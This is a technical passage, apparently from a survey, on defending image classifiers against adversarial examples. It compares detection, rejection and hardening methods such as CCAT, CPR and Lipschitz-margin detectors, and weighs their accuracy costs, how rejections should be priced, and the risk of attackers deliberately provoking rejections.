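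Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, avoid this by changing only the inputs that a detector has flagged. Their method builds on A²D, which detects attacks by measuring how easily a picture's label changes. The method treats a flagged picture's current label as wrong, changes the picture to make that label less likely until the label changes, and returns the new label.

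Like A²D, the method relies on attacks stopping just beyond the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method moved pictures by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.27, and a second change of about 0.0008 was enough to correct them. Morimoto and colleagues tested 1,000 successfully attacked pictures for each combination of three datasets and seven untargeted attacks, and recovered the correct label for 91% to 100% of them. A vote among 25 noisy copies of each picture recovered at most 82% on CIFAR-10 under any of the attacks.

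The method does worse when the attacker aims for an unlikely label. On CIFAR-10, when a one-step attack aimed for the label the classifier had ranked fifth, the method recovered only 12% of the pictures, compared with about 85% for an iterative attack. One-step attacks move the picture much further, and the nearest boundary may then lead to a third label that is also wrong.

Morimoto and colleagues also combined their method with A²D. With one detector setting, the system correctly labelled 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures but only 86% of clean ones. With another, it correctly labelled 75% of attacked pictures and 96% of clean ones. Accuracy on clean pictures falls because the method always changes the label of a flagged input, so every false alarm on a correctly labelled picture produces a wrong answer.

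An attacker could exploit this by making a small change that sets off the detector but leaves the classifier's label correct. The system itself would then replace the correct label. Morimoto and colleagues didn't test attacks designed against their method, so their success rates apply only to attackers who don't know about the method.

### The costs and gaps of hardening

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of hardened models with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design. At the budgets in the table above, the average loss was 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss was 13.96 points, and the other two hardly changed.

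Developers can recover some of this loss. MixedNUTS combines an ordinary network with a hardened one and reaches 95.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy is four points below the best. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a method that raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. Both gains are small compared with the 12.5 points lost to adversarial training.

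Training also takes much more computation. An ordinary weight update takes one forward and backward pass through the network. A ten-step attack adds ten more, so each update takes about eleven times as much computation. To make training on ImageNet feasible, *Generalist++* used three steps instead of ten, which reduces the factor to about four but searches less thoroughly for the worst change.

Hardening against one budget may help little against another. Robust accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows, as Tramèr's figures for the best classifiers of 2022 showed. The type of distance also matters, because an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single brightness value by 127 levels, about 16 times the limit in the standard ℓ∞ test.

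Hardened models can be worse than ordinary ones at handling accidental changes to their inputs. Croce and colleagues tested four models on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the types of corruption in that test set. Some researchers cited in *Auto-ART* propose retraining models as new kinds of attack appear, but this requires more training and leaves models exposed to each new attack until they are updated.

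### When other safeguards are cheaper

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model. They compare the expected cost of errors. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost through hardening. If every error costs the same, hardening pays only when

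p · A > z

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 points. This leaves out the computation needed for training, which is estimated at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of an ordinary model. The extra passes for a ten-step attack explain only a factor of about eleven, so the higher figures would have to include larger networks, more data or longer training.

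Their formula is generous to hardening in one respect, because it assumes that attacks fool the robust model no more often than ordinary inputs do. A more realistic version uses the model's robust accuracy r. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, hardening pays when

k · p · r > (1 − p) · z

On CIFAR-10, Bunzel's hardened models have an average robust accuracy of 53.44% and lose 7.59 points of clean accuracy. If all errors are equally harmful, such a model is worthwhile only when more than 12% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, one attack in about 700 inputs is enough.

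Other safeguards can reduce p with fewer drawbacks. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a security key before anyone can query the model, adding hand-written rules, and retraining every few months so that old attacks stop working. They also point out that attackers often have easier methods available. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record instead of the scan, and malware authors can buy standard tools that disguise a file.

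In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a government tax office in China, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Registration in person and a cryptographic key would have made this much harder, whatever the face recognition model did. For the antivirus product Cylance, however, they found few alternatives to a robust model. Anyone could install the product and study it, and attackers could disguise malware by adding text that it associated with trusted programs.

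The main reply is that p can change. Attackers choose the easiest route, so closing other routes makes attacks on the model more attractive, and a method that works once can be repeated or sold. Raff and colleagues accept this and expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest way to target companies that improve only their ordinary security. They recommend hardening models now for governments, banks, other valuable targets, and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. They also accept that an attack can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary error, for example when a fraudster moves borrowed money to a country that will not help recover it.

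The lack of known incidents is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, since a successful evasion may leave no trace. Casper and Mindermann report a steep rise in the misuse of AI and a more than tenfold increase in the vulnerabilities found in some critical software, due to new AI capabilities. Neither figure measures attacks on classifiers, but if AI also makes those easier to develop, an estimate of p based on past incidents will be too low. Raff and colleagues recommend that every operator have people carefully relabel a random sample of the model's predictions. The share of errors in that sample puts an upper limit on the share of successful attacks, including ones the detector missed.

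## Training a classifier that may reject, and pricing its rejections

A defender can harden a classifier and add a detector afterwards, or train the classifier and the rejection rule together so that each adapts to the other. Joint training requires the defender to decide in advance which inputs the system should reject and how heavily to penalize each rejection. A model trained with no penalty for rejecting changed inputs can reject ones it could easily have classified.

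### Rejecting likely mistakes

Most detectors try to recognise manipulated inputs. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that a hardened model should instead reject inputs it would misclassify, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. An ordinary classifier gets almost every attacked picture wrong, so the two aims are nearly the same. But adversarially trained classifiers label more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. A perfect detector of manipulation would discard all of those correct answers and still accept the clean pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

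Scores designed to detect manipulated inputs do poorly at finding a classifier's mistakes. Pang and colleagues attacked a hardened network at 8/255 and measured how well older scores separated its correct answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC was 58.8% for kernel density and 66.0% for local intrinsic dimensionality.

"True confidence", the probability that the model gives to the correct label, can be used to test how much a better score could achieve. Ordinary confidence is the probability the model gives to the label it chose. Computing true confidence requires knowing the correct label, so researchers can do it on a test set but not when the system is in use. Under attack, one hardened network was right 53.6% of the time. Rejecting its least confident answers, with a threshold that discarded at most 5% of the correct ones, raised accuracy on the rest to only 57.2%. Rejecting by true confidence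 raised it to 88.8%.

An operator may still want to know about attacks that fail, for example to ban the account responsible. The system can log a suspected attack and answer the query anyway.

### Training confidence and rejection together

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) uses the classifier's own confidence as the rejection score. The method, CCAT, trains the model to become less confident as an attack changes the picture more, and then rejects answers below a threshold. Half of each training batch is clean, with ordinary labels. For an attacked picture, the training target mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all labels. If the change has size r, the weight on the correct label is

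(1 − r/ε)¹⁰

With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a change of 0.02 halves this weight, and a change of 0.1 reduces it to under 2%. At the full budget, the target is 10% for each of the ten digits. This training is meant to keep confidence low even when an attacker exceeds the training budget, where ordinary hardened models often fail.

Pang and colleagues point out that this approach trains the probability of the correct label but, in use, relies on the highest probability, which belongs to a wrong label when the input is misclassified. They add a small network that shares most of the classifier's layers and outputs a correction A(x) between 0 and 1. Multiplying the highest probability by A(x) gives a "rectified confidence", and they train A so that this matches the probability of the correct label.

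Two thresholds together can provably separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the system first rejects every answer with a confidence of 1/2 or less. If a remaining answer is right, its true confidence (the probability given to the correct label) is above 1/2. If it is wrong, its true confidence is below 1/2, because the probabilities add up to 1. A second threshold of 1/2 on true confidence would then remove every mistake. The same holds for rectified confidence if A is off by at most ξ/2 and the first threshold rises to 1/(2 − ξ).

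With ξ = 0.2, for example, the first threshold is 0.56, so an answer with a confidence of 0.8 passes it. If the answer is right, the ideal correction is 1, so A is at least 0.9 and the rectified confidence is at least 0.72. If it is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most 0.2, so the ideal correction is at most 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, A is at most 0.35, and the rectified confidence is at most 0.28.

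The proof assumes that A stays accurate on the attacked input, which an adaptive attacker would try to prevent. Pang and colleagues argue that this accuracy is easier to achieve than robust classification. Chen and colleagues, who extended Tramèr's result to cases where rejections are penalized, later attacked the classifier and the correction together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they measured 48.8% robust accuracy with detection, slightly less than the 50.0% they got from an adversarially trained network with a plain confidence threshold. They used rectified confidence without the first threshold that the theorem requires, so they tested the score but not the two-threshold version.

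For a task with two labels, *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains a function f, whose sign gives the label, and a separate function r, which rejects the input when its value is zero or less, so rejection need not depend on confidence. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. The value of c must lie between 0 and 1/2, because at 0 the model could reject everything without penalty, and at 1/2 or more it would do at least as well by guessing.

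Training lowers the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. This loss jumps between fixed values and has no useful gradient, so Kato and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that changes gradually. One part of the bound grows when an attack can get a wrong answer accepted, and the other grows when an attack can provoke a rejection. Their proof of how well the result carries over to new data covers only linear models.

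*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) introduced GAT, the defence with one detector per label that Tramèr and colleagues later attacked. The detector for "cat", for example, trains on unaltered pictures of cats and attacked pictures of other things. The system can use an ordinary classifier to choose a label, then pass the picture to that label's detector. Alternatively, it can return the label whose detector gives the highest score, and reject the picture if that score is too low.

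The second arrangement withstood Tramèr and colleagues' attacks better than the first, but an ordinary hardened classifier does better than both. Yin and colleagues wrote about performance guarantees, but they trained and tested the detectors with PGD, so their results prove nothing about other attacks. Perhaps more importantly, they also observed that inputs that get a confident answer from these detectors have features that people recognise, probably because each detector has to learn what its class looks like.

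### Deflection

If a detector accepts only pictures that look like the class they are assigned, an attacker who wants the label "truck" has to make a picture that looks like a truck. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) call this deflection in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*. They combined three detection mechanisms in a capsule network, which represents each class with its own group of neurons (a capsule).

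*DARCCC* (2018), an earlier paper on such networks, explains why the pictures change. The network redraws its input from the capsule of the class it has predicted. Usually only the correct capsule produces a sensible drawing, so a large difference between the input and the drawing suggests an attack. An attacker who wants to avoid detection must also reduce this difference, which pulls the picture towards the target class. In randomly chosen examples of successful attacks that used trousers as the target class for pictures of clothes, only the attacks on the capsule network looked like trousers. No attack on that network turned a shoe into trousers.

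The share of attacks that get through depends on the data. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) reports the best results on MNIST, where the capsule network detected every black-box PGD attack. Carlini–Wagner attacks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, escaped detection most often. The check also catches some accidental errors. Drawing lines across MNIST digits raised the network's error rate to 19.6%, but the undetected rate was 0.1%. Blurring was harder to catch, with an error rate of 10.3% and an undetected rate of 4.1%.

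Qin and colleagues asked people to label the pictures their attacks produced. The undetected ones often looked like the target class, so people gave them the same label as the network did. Qin and colleagues argue that such pictures are no longer adversarial. This is a fair objection to robust risk, which keeps the original label for every picture within the budget, no matter how different the picture looks.

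How useful deflection is depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to get a forbidden photograph past a filter fails if the photograph must stop showing the forbidden content, but one who wants a car to misread a stop sign succeeds even if a human driver would misread it too. Only some undetected attacks resemble the target class, and others still fool the network but not a person.

### What a rejection costs

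Chen and colleagues used CCAT to show that when rejecting a changed input carries no penalty, a classifier can score well even if tiny changes can make it reject nearly every input. On MNIST, CCAT rejects only 1.8% of clean digits and has 75.5% robust accuracy with detection for changes of up to 0.4, compared with the 0.3 used in training. The adversarially trained networks in the same comparison scored zero, even with a confidence threshold. But for 99.3% of the test digits, some change of at most 0.02, or about five brightness levels out of 255, makes CCAT reject. An ordinary hardened network still labels about 89% of digits correctly under changes 15 times as large.

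CCAT behaves much as it was trained to. For a perturbation of size 0.02, its training target gives the correct digit a probability of only about 55%, while clean digits normally get far higher confidence. Robust accuracy with detection hides the problem because it does not penalize these rejections.

Chen and colleagues therefore introduce a rejection loss, a price between 0 and 1 for rejecting an input that an attacker has changed by a distance r. They study prices that fall, or at least never rise, as the change grows. A step loss charges the full price up to some fraction of the budget and nothing beyond it. A ramp loss falls gradually:

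ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

With t = 2, the loss for rejecting a change is 0.56 if the change uses a quarter of the budget and 0.25 if it uses half. The total robust loss assumes that the attacker picks the outcome with the highest loss for each input. If any change within the budget leads the classifier to accept the input and give a wrong answer, the loss is 1. Otherwise, it is the loss for the smallest change that the classifier rejects, or 0 if it rejects none.

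Developers often don't know what a rejection will cost their users. Chen and colleagues recommend that they publish a robustness curve, which plots the following share of inputs for each a from 0 to 1:

A(a) = Pr( f(x′) = y for every x′ within aε of x, and f(x″) ∈ {y, ⊥} for every x″ within ε of x )

The curve A(a) gives the system's accuracy when it must answer correctly up to a fraction a of the perturbation budget and may reject beyond that. A(0) is robust accuracy with detection, and A(1) is ordinary robust accuracy. The curve is flat for a classifier that never rejects. Readers can use the curve to calculate the total loss under their own choice of rejection loss. The total is 1 − A(a) for a step loss that ends at a, and the area above the curve for a ramp loss with t = 1.

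CCAT's curve on MNIST starts at 75.5% and is still at 74.8% when a = 0.01, which corresponds to an input change of 0.004, or about one brightness level. At a = 0.05 the curve has fallen to 0.6%.

A rejection penalty that falls as the change to the input grows suits a user who cares about harmless small changes. It works less well for an operator who fears sabotage, because someone has to deal with a rejected input whether the attacker changed it by two levels or by eight. ATRO's flat penalty c describes that burden better. Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty could also depend on the input itself, and leave this for later work.

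### Rejecting everything near the boundary

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers a system that rejects every input within δε of a classifier's decision boundary. At each point a of the robustness curve, the share of inputs on which this system fails is at most the original classifier's robust risk at (a + δ)ε or (1 − δ)ε, whichever distance is larger. Each distance corresponds to one way the system can fail on an input that the classifier labels correctly. The system may reject the input after a change of up to aε. The changed input is then within δε of the boundary, so the original input is within (a + δ)ε of it. Or the system may accept a wrong answer after a change of up to ε. The changed input is then more than δε beyond the boundary, so the original input is less than (1 − δ)ε from it.

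If ε = 8 brightness levels and δ = 1/4, the system rejects everything within 2 levels of the boundary. What an attacker can achieve depends on how far the clean picture is from the boundary.

| Distance of the clean picture from the boundary | Classifier alone | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 levels | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| 6 to 8 levels | Wrong answer | Rejection, but only with a change of at least 4 levels |
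| 8 to 10 levels | Nothing | Rejection, but only with a change of at least 6 levels |
| Over 10 levels | Nothing | Nothing |

For example, if a picture is 7 levels from the boundary, an attacker must push it more than 2 levels past the boundary to get a wrong answer accepted. That takes a change of more than 9 levels, which exceeds the budget. A change of less than 5 levels leaves the picture more than 2 levels from the boundary, so the system still answers correctly. If the classifier makes no mistakes on clean pictures and none of them lies within 6 levels of the boundary, the system has no loss under any step price that ends at or before half the budget.

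In exchange for this gain, the new system can be made to reject the pictures between 8 and 10 levels, which the classifier alone would have answered correctly under every allowed change. With δ = 1/4, the system does at least as well as the classifier when a is at most 3/4, and may do worse when a is larger. Increasing δ protects more pictures from wrong answers but exposes more of them to rejection under large changes. Since no better general bound exists, this trade-off is unavoidable for some data. It is usually worthwhile when the price of a rejection falls as the change grows, because the additional rejections happen under large changes, where the price is lowest.

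### Consistent prediction-based rejection

The theorem's rule requires a search of every input near the one received. Consistent prediction-based rejection, or CPR, replaces this with a short attack on a hardened classifier:

1. Run the classifier on the input and note the label.
2. Starting from the input, take ten gradient steps that make this label less likely, and stay within a small distance called the consistency radius.
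3. Run the classifier on the result. If the label has changed, reject the input. Otherwise return the label.

Chen and colleagues choose the radius so that CPR rejects about 5% of the clean pictures that the classifier labels correctly (1% on MNIST). For CIFAR-10 the radius is 1.4 brightness levels, and the attack budget is 8. The theorem suggests that such a system has to be robust only up to 6.6 levels. Strictly, the theorem covers only two labels and a complete search. Each answer takes ten forward and backward passes plus two more forward passes.

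They attacked CPR in two ways. One attack searches for a picture that gets the same wrong label before and after CPR's internal search, so that CPR accepts it. The internal search has no usable gradient, so they computed the gradient as if that search left the picture unchanged. The other attack aims to cause a rejection with a small change, mainly by lowering the classifier's confidence. They ran each attack for 200 steps with several step sizes and restarts, and also ran AutoAttack. One version of CPR had a robust accuracy with detection of 61.5% under AutoAttack alone, and the attack designed for CPR lowered this to 57.2%.

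The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10, so lower is better. "Free" means that only rejecting a clean picture adds to the loss. The step penalty ends at a tenth of the budget, and the ramp penalty has t = 2. All the models were trained on attacks of up to 8/255, so the attacks at 16/255 are larger than any used in training.

| Method | 8/255, free | 8/255, step | 8/255, ramp | 16/255, free | 16/255, step | 16/255, ramp |
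|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Extra "reject" label | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.518 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
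| Adversarial training, CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.836 |
| TRADES, CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.787 |

The version with an extra label comes from work on certified classifiers, and Chen and colleagues trained it without the certification. CCAT does worst even when rejection carries no penalty, partly because Chen and colleagues attacked it harder than its developers had. Most of its apparent robustness to larger changes on CIFAR-10 came from weak testing. At 16/255, its robust accuracy with detection was 38.2% under the developers' attack and 8.8% under the stronger one.

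CPR beats every baseline in the table, but the gain is moderate. The TRADES network without rejection would have a loss of 0.513 at 8/255, so CPR avoids failure on about eight more pictures in a hundred. At 16/255, CPR still fails on 78% of pictures. The networks were small by current standards. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured robustness on 1,000 pictures.

CPR also does fairly well by Pang and colleagues' standard. Of 1,000 clean pictures, the TRADES network labels about 821 correctly and 179 incorrectly. CPR rejects 96 of the 1,000, including about 55 that the network labels incorrectly.

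### When one protection weakens another

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) examines the conflict between clean performance and robustness in a classifier with two labels and fixed boundaries, where the defender chooses only the region in which the classifier abstains. The nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects. The adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that it mislabels and accepts. Al Makdah and colleagues prove that enlarging the region always raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, because the added region contains some clean inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly and some attacked inputs that it had mislabelled.

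Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes follow bell curves centred at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary is at 0. An attacker can move any input by 1 towards the other class.

| Abstain region | Nominal error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| −1 to 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

The higher nominal error consists entirely of rejections, since the classifier mislabels no additional clean inputs. Because the theorem holds the boundaries fixed, it doesn't rule out reducing both errors by retraining the classifier, and it doesn't show that moving the boundaries would work as well as abstaining. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Balcan and others that, against one type of attacker, a classifier can be safe if it may abstain but not if it must always answer.

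Defences against different attacks can also interfere with each other. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tested 30 pairs of defences on small pictures of clothes (FMNIST) and photographs of faces (UTKFace). Adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 76.6% on the clothes and 37.4% on the faces. They then pruned the networks, removing some parameters to disable possible backdoors, and robust accuracy fell to 46.0% on the clothes and zero on the faces. Clean accuracy rose to about the level of an undefended network, which suggests that pruning had undone much of the adversarial training. Adjusting the strength of both defences did not help. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of attack involve overlapping parameters.

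They also propose a checklist, Def\Con, for predicting such conflicts without running the experiment. It predicts a conflict if a later defence overwrites an earlier one's changes at the same stage of development, or removes something the earlier defence relies on. For example, some owners mark a model as theirs by planting a harmless backdoor in it, and fine-tuning to remove backdoors erases the mark. Def\Con was right about 27 of the 30 pairs, but it wrongly predicted that adversarial training and pruning would work together.

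A detector that uses a model's internal features or margins depends on the model's exact weights, so a defender who prunes or retrains the model should at least measure the detector's error rates again and reset its threshold. Duddu and colleagues left out defences that detect attacked inputs, so their results do not show how pruning affects a detector.

### Thresholds and fallbacks when attackers provoke rejections

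Developers usually set a rejection threshold on clean data, as Chen and colleagues did. This limits false alarms in normal use, but it doesn't limit how many rejections an attacker can cause, so an attacker can disrupt a service just by lowering the model's confidence.

The right-hand end of the robustness curve measures this risk. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the TRADES network without rejection classifies 48.7% of pictures correctly under attack. With CPR, an attacker can cause a wrong answer or a rejection on at least 54.1%, so the system answers correctly under attack on at most 45.9%. The difference is much larger on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where TRADES without rejection is right on 89.3% of digits under attack. CPR raises robust accuracy with detection to 95.8%, but an attacker can prevent a correct answer on at least 99.6% of digits. The consistency radius there is 0.1, a third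 of the budget, so an attacker can easily push a digit into the region that CPR rejects.

These figures give a rough estimate of when rejection is worthwhile. Suppose every input is under attack, and a provoked rejection is c times as bad as a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the loss is 0.513 without rejection and at least 0.429 + 0.112c with CPR, so CPR helps only if c is below about 0.75. On MNIST, the loss is 0.107 without rejection and at least 0.042 + 0.954c with CPR, so c has to be below about 0.07. Rejection may be acceptable if a clerk can read the rejected digit in a few seconds, but if it stops a production line, the hardened classifier alone is probably better.

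When a system has several thresholds, such as one per class in GAT, Al Makdah and colleagues' analysis suggests how to divide the permitted rejections among them. They fix a limit on nominal error and look for the abstain region with the lowest adversarial error. For inputs described by a single number, the best region reaches that limit, and widening it slightly at any edge prevents the same number of successful attacks per clean input lost. So if one class's threshold stops more attacks per false alarm than another's, the defender should tighten the first and loosen the second.

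Whatever handles rejected inputs needs enough capacity for an attack as well as for a normal day. Suppose a service gets 100,000 inputs a day and rejects 1% of them, and its staff can review 3,000 rejections a day. An attacker who causes 5,000 more rejections in a day leaves half the queue unread, including rejected inputs from honest users. Loosening the threshold to clear the queue would let the attacker follow up with attacks that the usual threshold would have stopped. Limiting reviews per account is safer, although an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit.

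Changes small enough to fit the usual budgets seldom mislead people, so a human reviewer can often supply the correct label, which mitigates the detected attack. But the reviewer may not have enough time. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that rejects a speed limit sign and needs a person to adjust the speed, and Al Makdah and colleagues suggest that an uncertain car should ask a human to take control. Both approaches require the driver to be paying attention and to have a few seconds to react.

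A second model can immediately label the inputs that the first model rejects, but an attacker can craft an input that the first rejects and the second mislabels. If the second model always answers, the combined system never rejects anything, so its developers have to report ordinary robust accuracy for the pair, measured with attacks on both models together.

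## Proving that attacks will be detected

A certificate of detection replaces tests against particular attacks with a proof. Some researchers prove that the detector rejects every attack that stays within the budget and changes the classifier's label. Wong and Kolter (2017) gave an early version of this guarantee in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, and acknowledged that such a detector may also flag clean inputs. Others try to prove that everything the detector flags is an attack, and accept that some attacks will get through.

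A guarantee against missed attacks suits an access gate that can ask for a second form of identification, while a guarantee against false alarms suits a service that bans accounts automatically. Either guarantee is trivial to achieve alone, since a detector that rejects every input misses no attacks and one that rejects no inputs raises no false alarms.

Guarantees against false alarms are rarer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026), say that CTT, a detector from 2020, has one. But in their tests on CIFAR-10, CTT's strict setting flagged 3.0% of clean pictures and caught only 17% of the smallest PGD attacks. The guarantee evidently depends on conditions that some clean pictures did not meet. Zhang and colleagues designed their own detectors to miss no attacks.

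### The margin test

If a classifier's scores can't change quickly, an attacker with a small budget can only just get across a decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the scores change:

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂

Here f(x) is the list of scores, and both distances are ℓ2. For a function of a single number, L is the steepest slope.

Suppose the classifier labels a clean picture x "ship" with margin q(x), and an attacker changes x into x̂, which the classifier labels "truck" with margin q(x̂).

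1. At x, the ship score is at least q(x) above the truck score.
2. At x̂, the truck score is at least q(x̂) above the ship score.
3. The difference between the two scores has therefore shifted by at least q(x) + q(x̂).
4. A change of length ε moves the whole list of scores by at most Lε. The difference shifts most when one score falls and the other rises by Lε/√2 each, which gives √2·Lε in total.

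It follows that

q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x)

The defender doesn't know x, but the margin at x can't be negative. Rejecting every input with a margin of √2·Lε or less therefore catches every label-changing attack within the budget, however the attacker found it.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.42. The table shows the results for three clean pictures and for attacks on them, at this threshold and at half this value.

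| Margin of the clean picture | Largest margin an attack can give a wrong label | Threshold 0.42 | Threshold 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | No attack changes the label | Accepts the clean picture | Accepts the clean picture |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | Rejects the clean picture and the attack | Accepts the clean picture, rejects the attack |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | Rejects the clean picture and the attack | Rejects the clean picture, may accept the attack |

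At a threshold of 0.42, the system rejects every clean picture with a margin of 0.42 or less. These are exactly the pictures whose labels the Lipschitz bound can't protect, so the only clean pictures the system answers are those the bound already protects without a detector. Its certified robust accuracy with detection is therefore no higher than the classifier's certified accuracy at the same budget. However, the detector does make the system reject attacks on the vulnerable pictures instead of giving a wrong answer.

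The lower threshold still protects every picture that the system accepts when clean. This is the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem, expressed as a margin. But the lower threshold can let through attacks on pictures that the system rejects even when clean, which Zhang and colleagues' definition forbids.

### Estimating the constant for ordinary networks

Some networks, such as SortNet, are designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues report that on SortNet the margin test rejects every successful attack on CIFAR-10 and flags 10.5% of clean pictures at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. They compare this with a detector that flags any input whose certified radius is below ε, which flags 59.0% of clean pictures at 0.3. That radius is q(x)/(√2·L), so the two tests are identical when they use the same constants. The difference between 31.5% and 59.0% must therefore come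 from different constants or from how they computed the radius, and it is not evidence that the margin test is better.

For an ordinary network, the usual way to bound L is to multiply the bounds for its layers. If each of ten layers can double a difference, the product is 1,024, and the threshold becomes so high that the system rejects everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a local value L′ for each input. Their simpler detector works like this:

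1. Note the input's label and its margin q(z).
2. Run a short attack of up to ten steps from z, stay within ε, and stop if the label changes. Call the result z′.
3. Measure q(z′), the margin of the original label at z′, which is negative if another label has overtaken it.
4. Set L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2·ε), and reject the input if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε.

Substituting L′ into the last step gives q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an input exactly when the short attack changes its label. This is CPR's rule with a search radius equal to the full budget, and it resembles A²D, which also attacks each input. The Lipschitz analysis adds a condition under which the rule is guaranteed to work.

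Their other detector also moves the input in the opposite direction, to a nearby point where the classifier is more confident. It rejects inputs that lie far from this point, because attacked pictures tend to be near a boundary. The table gives its results against an iterative attack that ignored the detector.

| Network and data | Budget (ℓ2) | Attacks rejected | Clean pictures rejected | Attacks that met the condition |
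|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 53.5% | 76.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

These budgets are small. An ℓ2 change of 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each value by less than half a brightness level. Even at this budget, the detector rejects three clean pictures in ten.

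Zhang and colleagues call the last column the certified share. An attack counts toward it if L′ is at least as large as the slope needed to get from the clean original to the wrong label. Checking this requires the original picture, so an operator can't tell which rejections meet the condition. An ordinary certificate covers every attack within the budget, but this condition applies to only one attacked picture at a time, so the share can fall when the attack changes.

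The share did fall on CIFAR-10, to between 5% and 30.5%, when Zhang and colleagues searched for the wrong label with the largest margin, although the detector still rejected every attack. On ImageNet, at most 0.9% of pictures yielded an attack that got through, or 2.8% with the simpler detector. Taking the largest of several estimates of L′ raised the share on CIFAR-10 to between 67.5% and 99%, but it also makes the detector reject more clean pictures and roughly doubles the running time.

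The high detection rates therefore apply mostly to the attacks they tried. Their adaptive attack did not try to mislead the detector's own ten-step search, as Chen and colleagues' attack on CPR did, so a stronger test is still possible.

On ImageNet the detectors take 0.19 and 0.42 seconds per picture, compared with 3.76 seconds for randomized smoothing. Zhang and colleagues say that a car's vision system has only tens of milliseconds, so both detectors are still too slow for that use on the hardware used in the experiments.

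### Cheaper detection through hardening

The rule also explains why the detector rejects so many clean pictures. On an ordinary network, a short attack can change the label of most clean pictures, and a detector that searches for such attacks can't distinguish a vulnerable clean picture from an attacked one. Adversarial training moves the decision boundaries away from clean pictures, so the search succeeds on fewer of them and the detector rejects fewer.

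Zhang and colleagues trained the VGG16 network on PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and left the detector unchanged. At ε = 0.5, the share of clean pictures the detector rejected fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and it still caught 99.6% of PGD attacks. At ε = 0.1, the share fell from 29.9% to 7.6%. Training on pictures with random noise helped less, lowering the share at ε = 0.5 to 51.5%.

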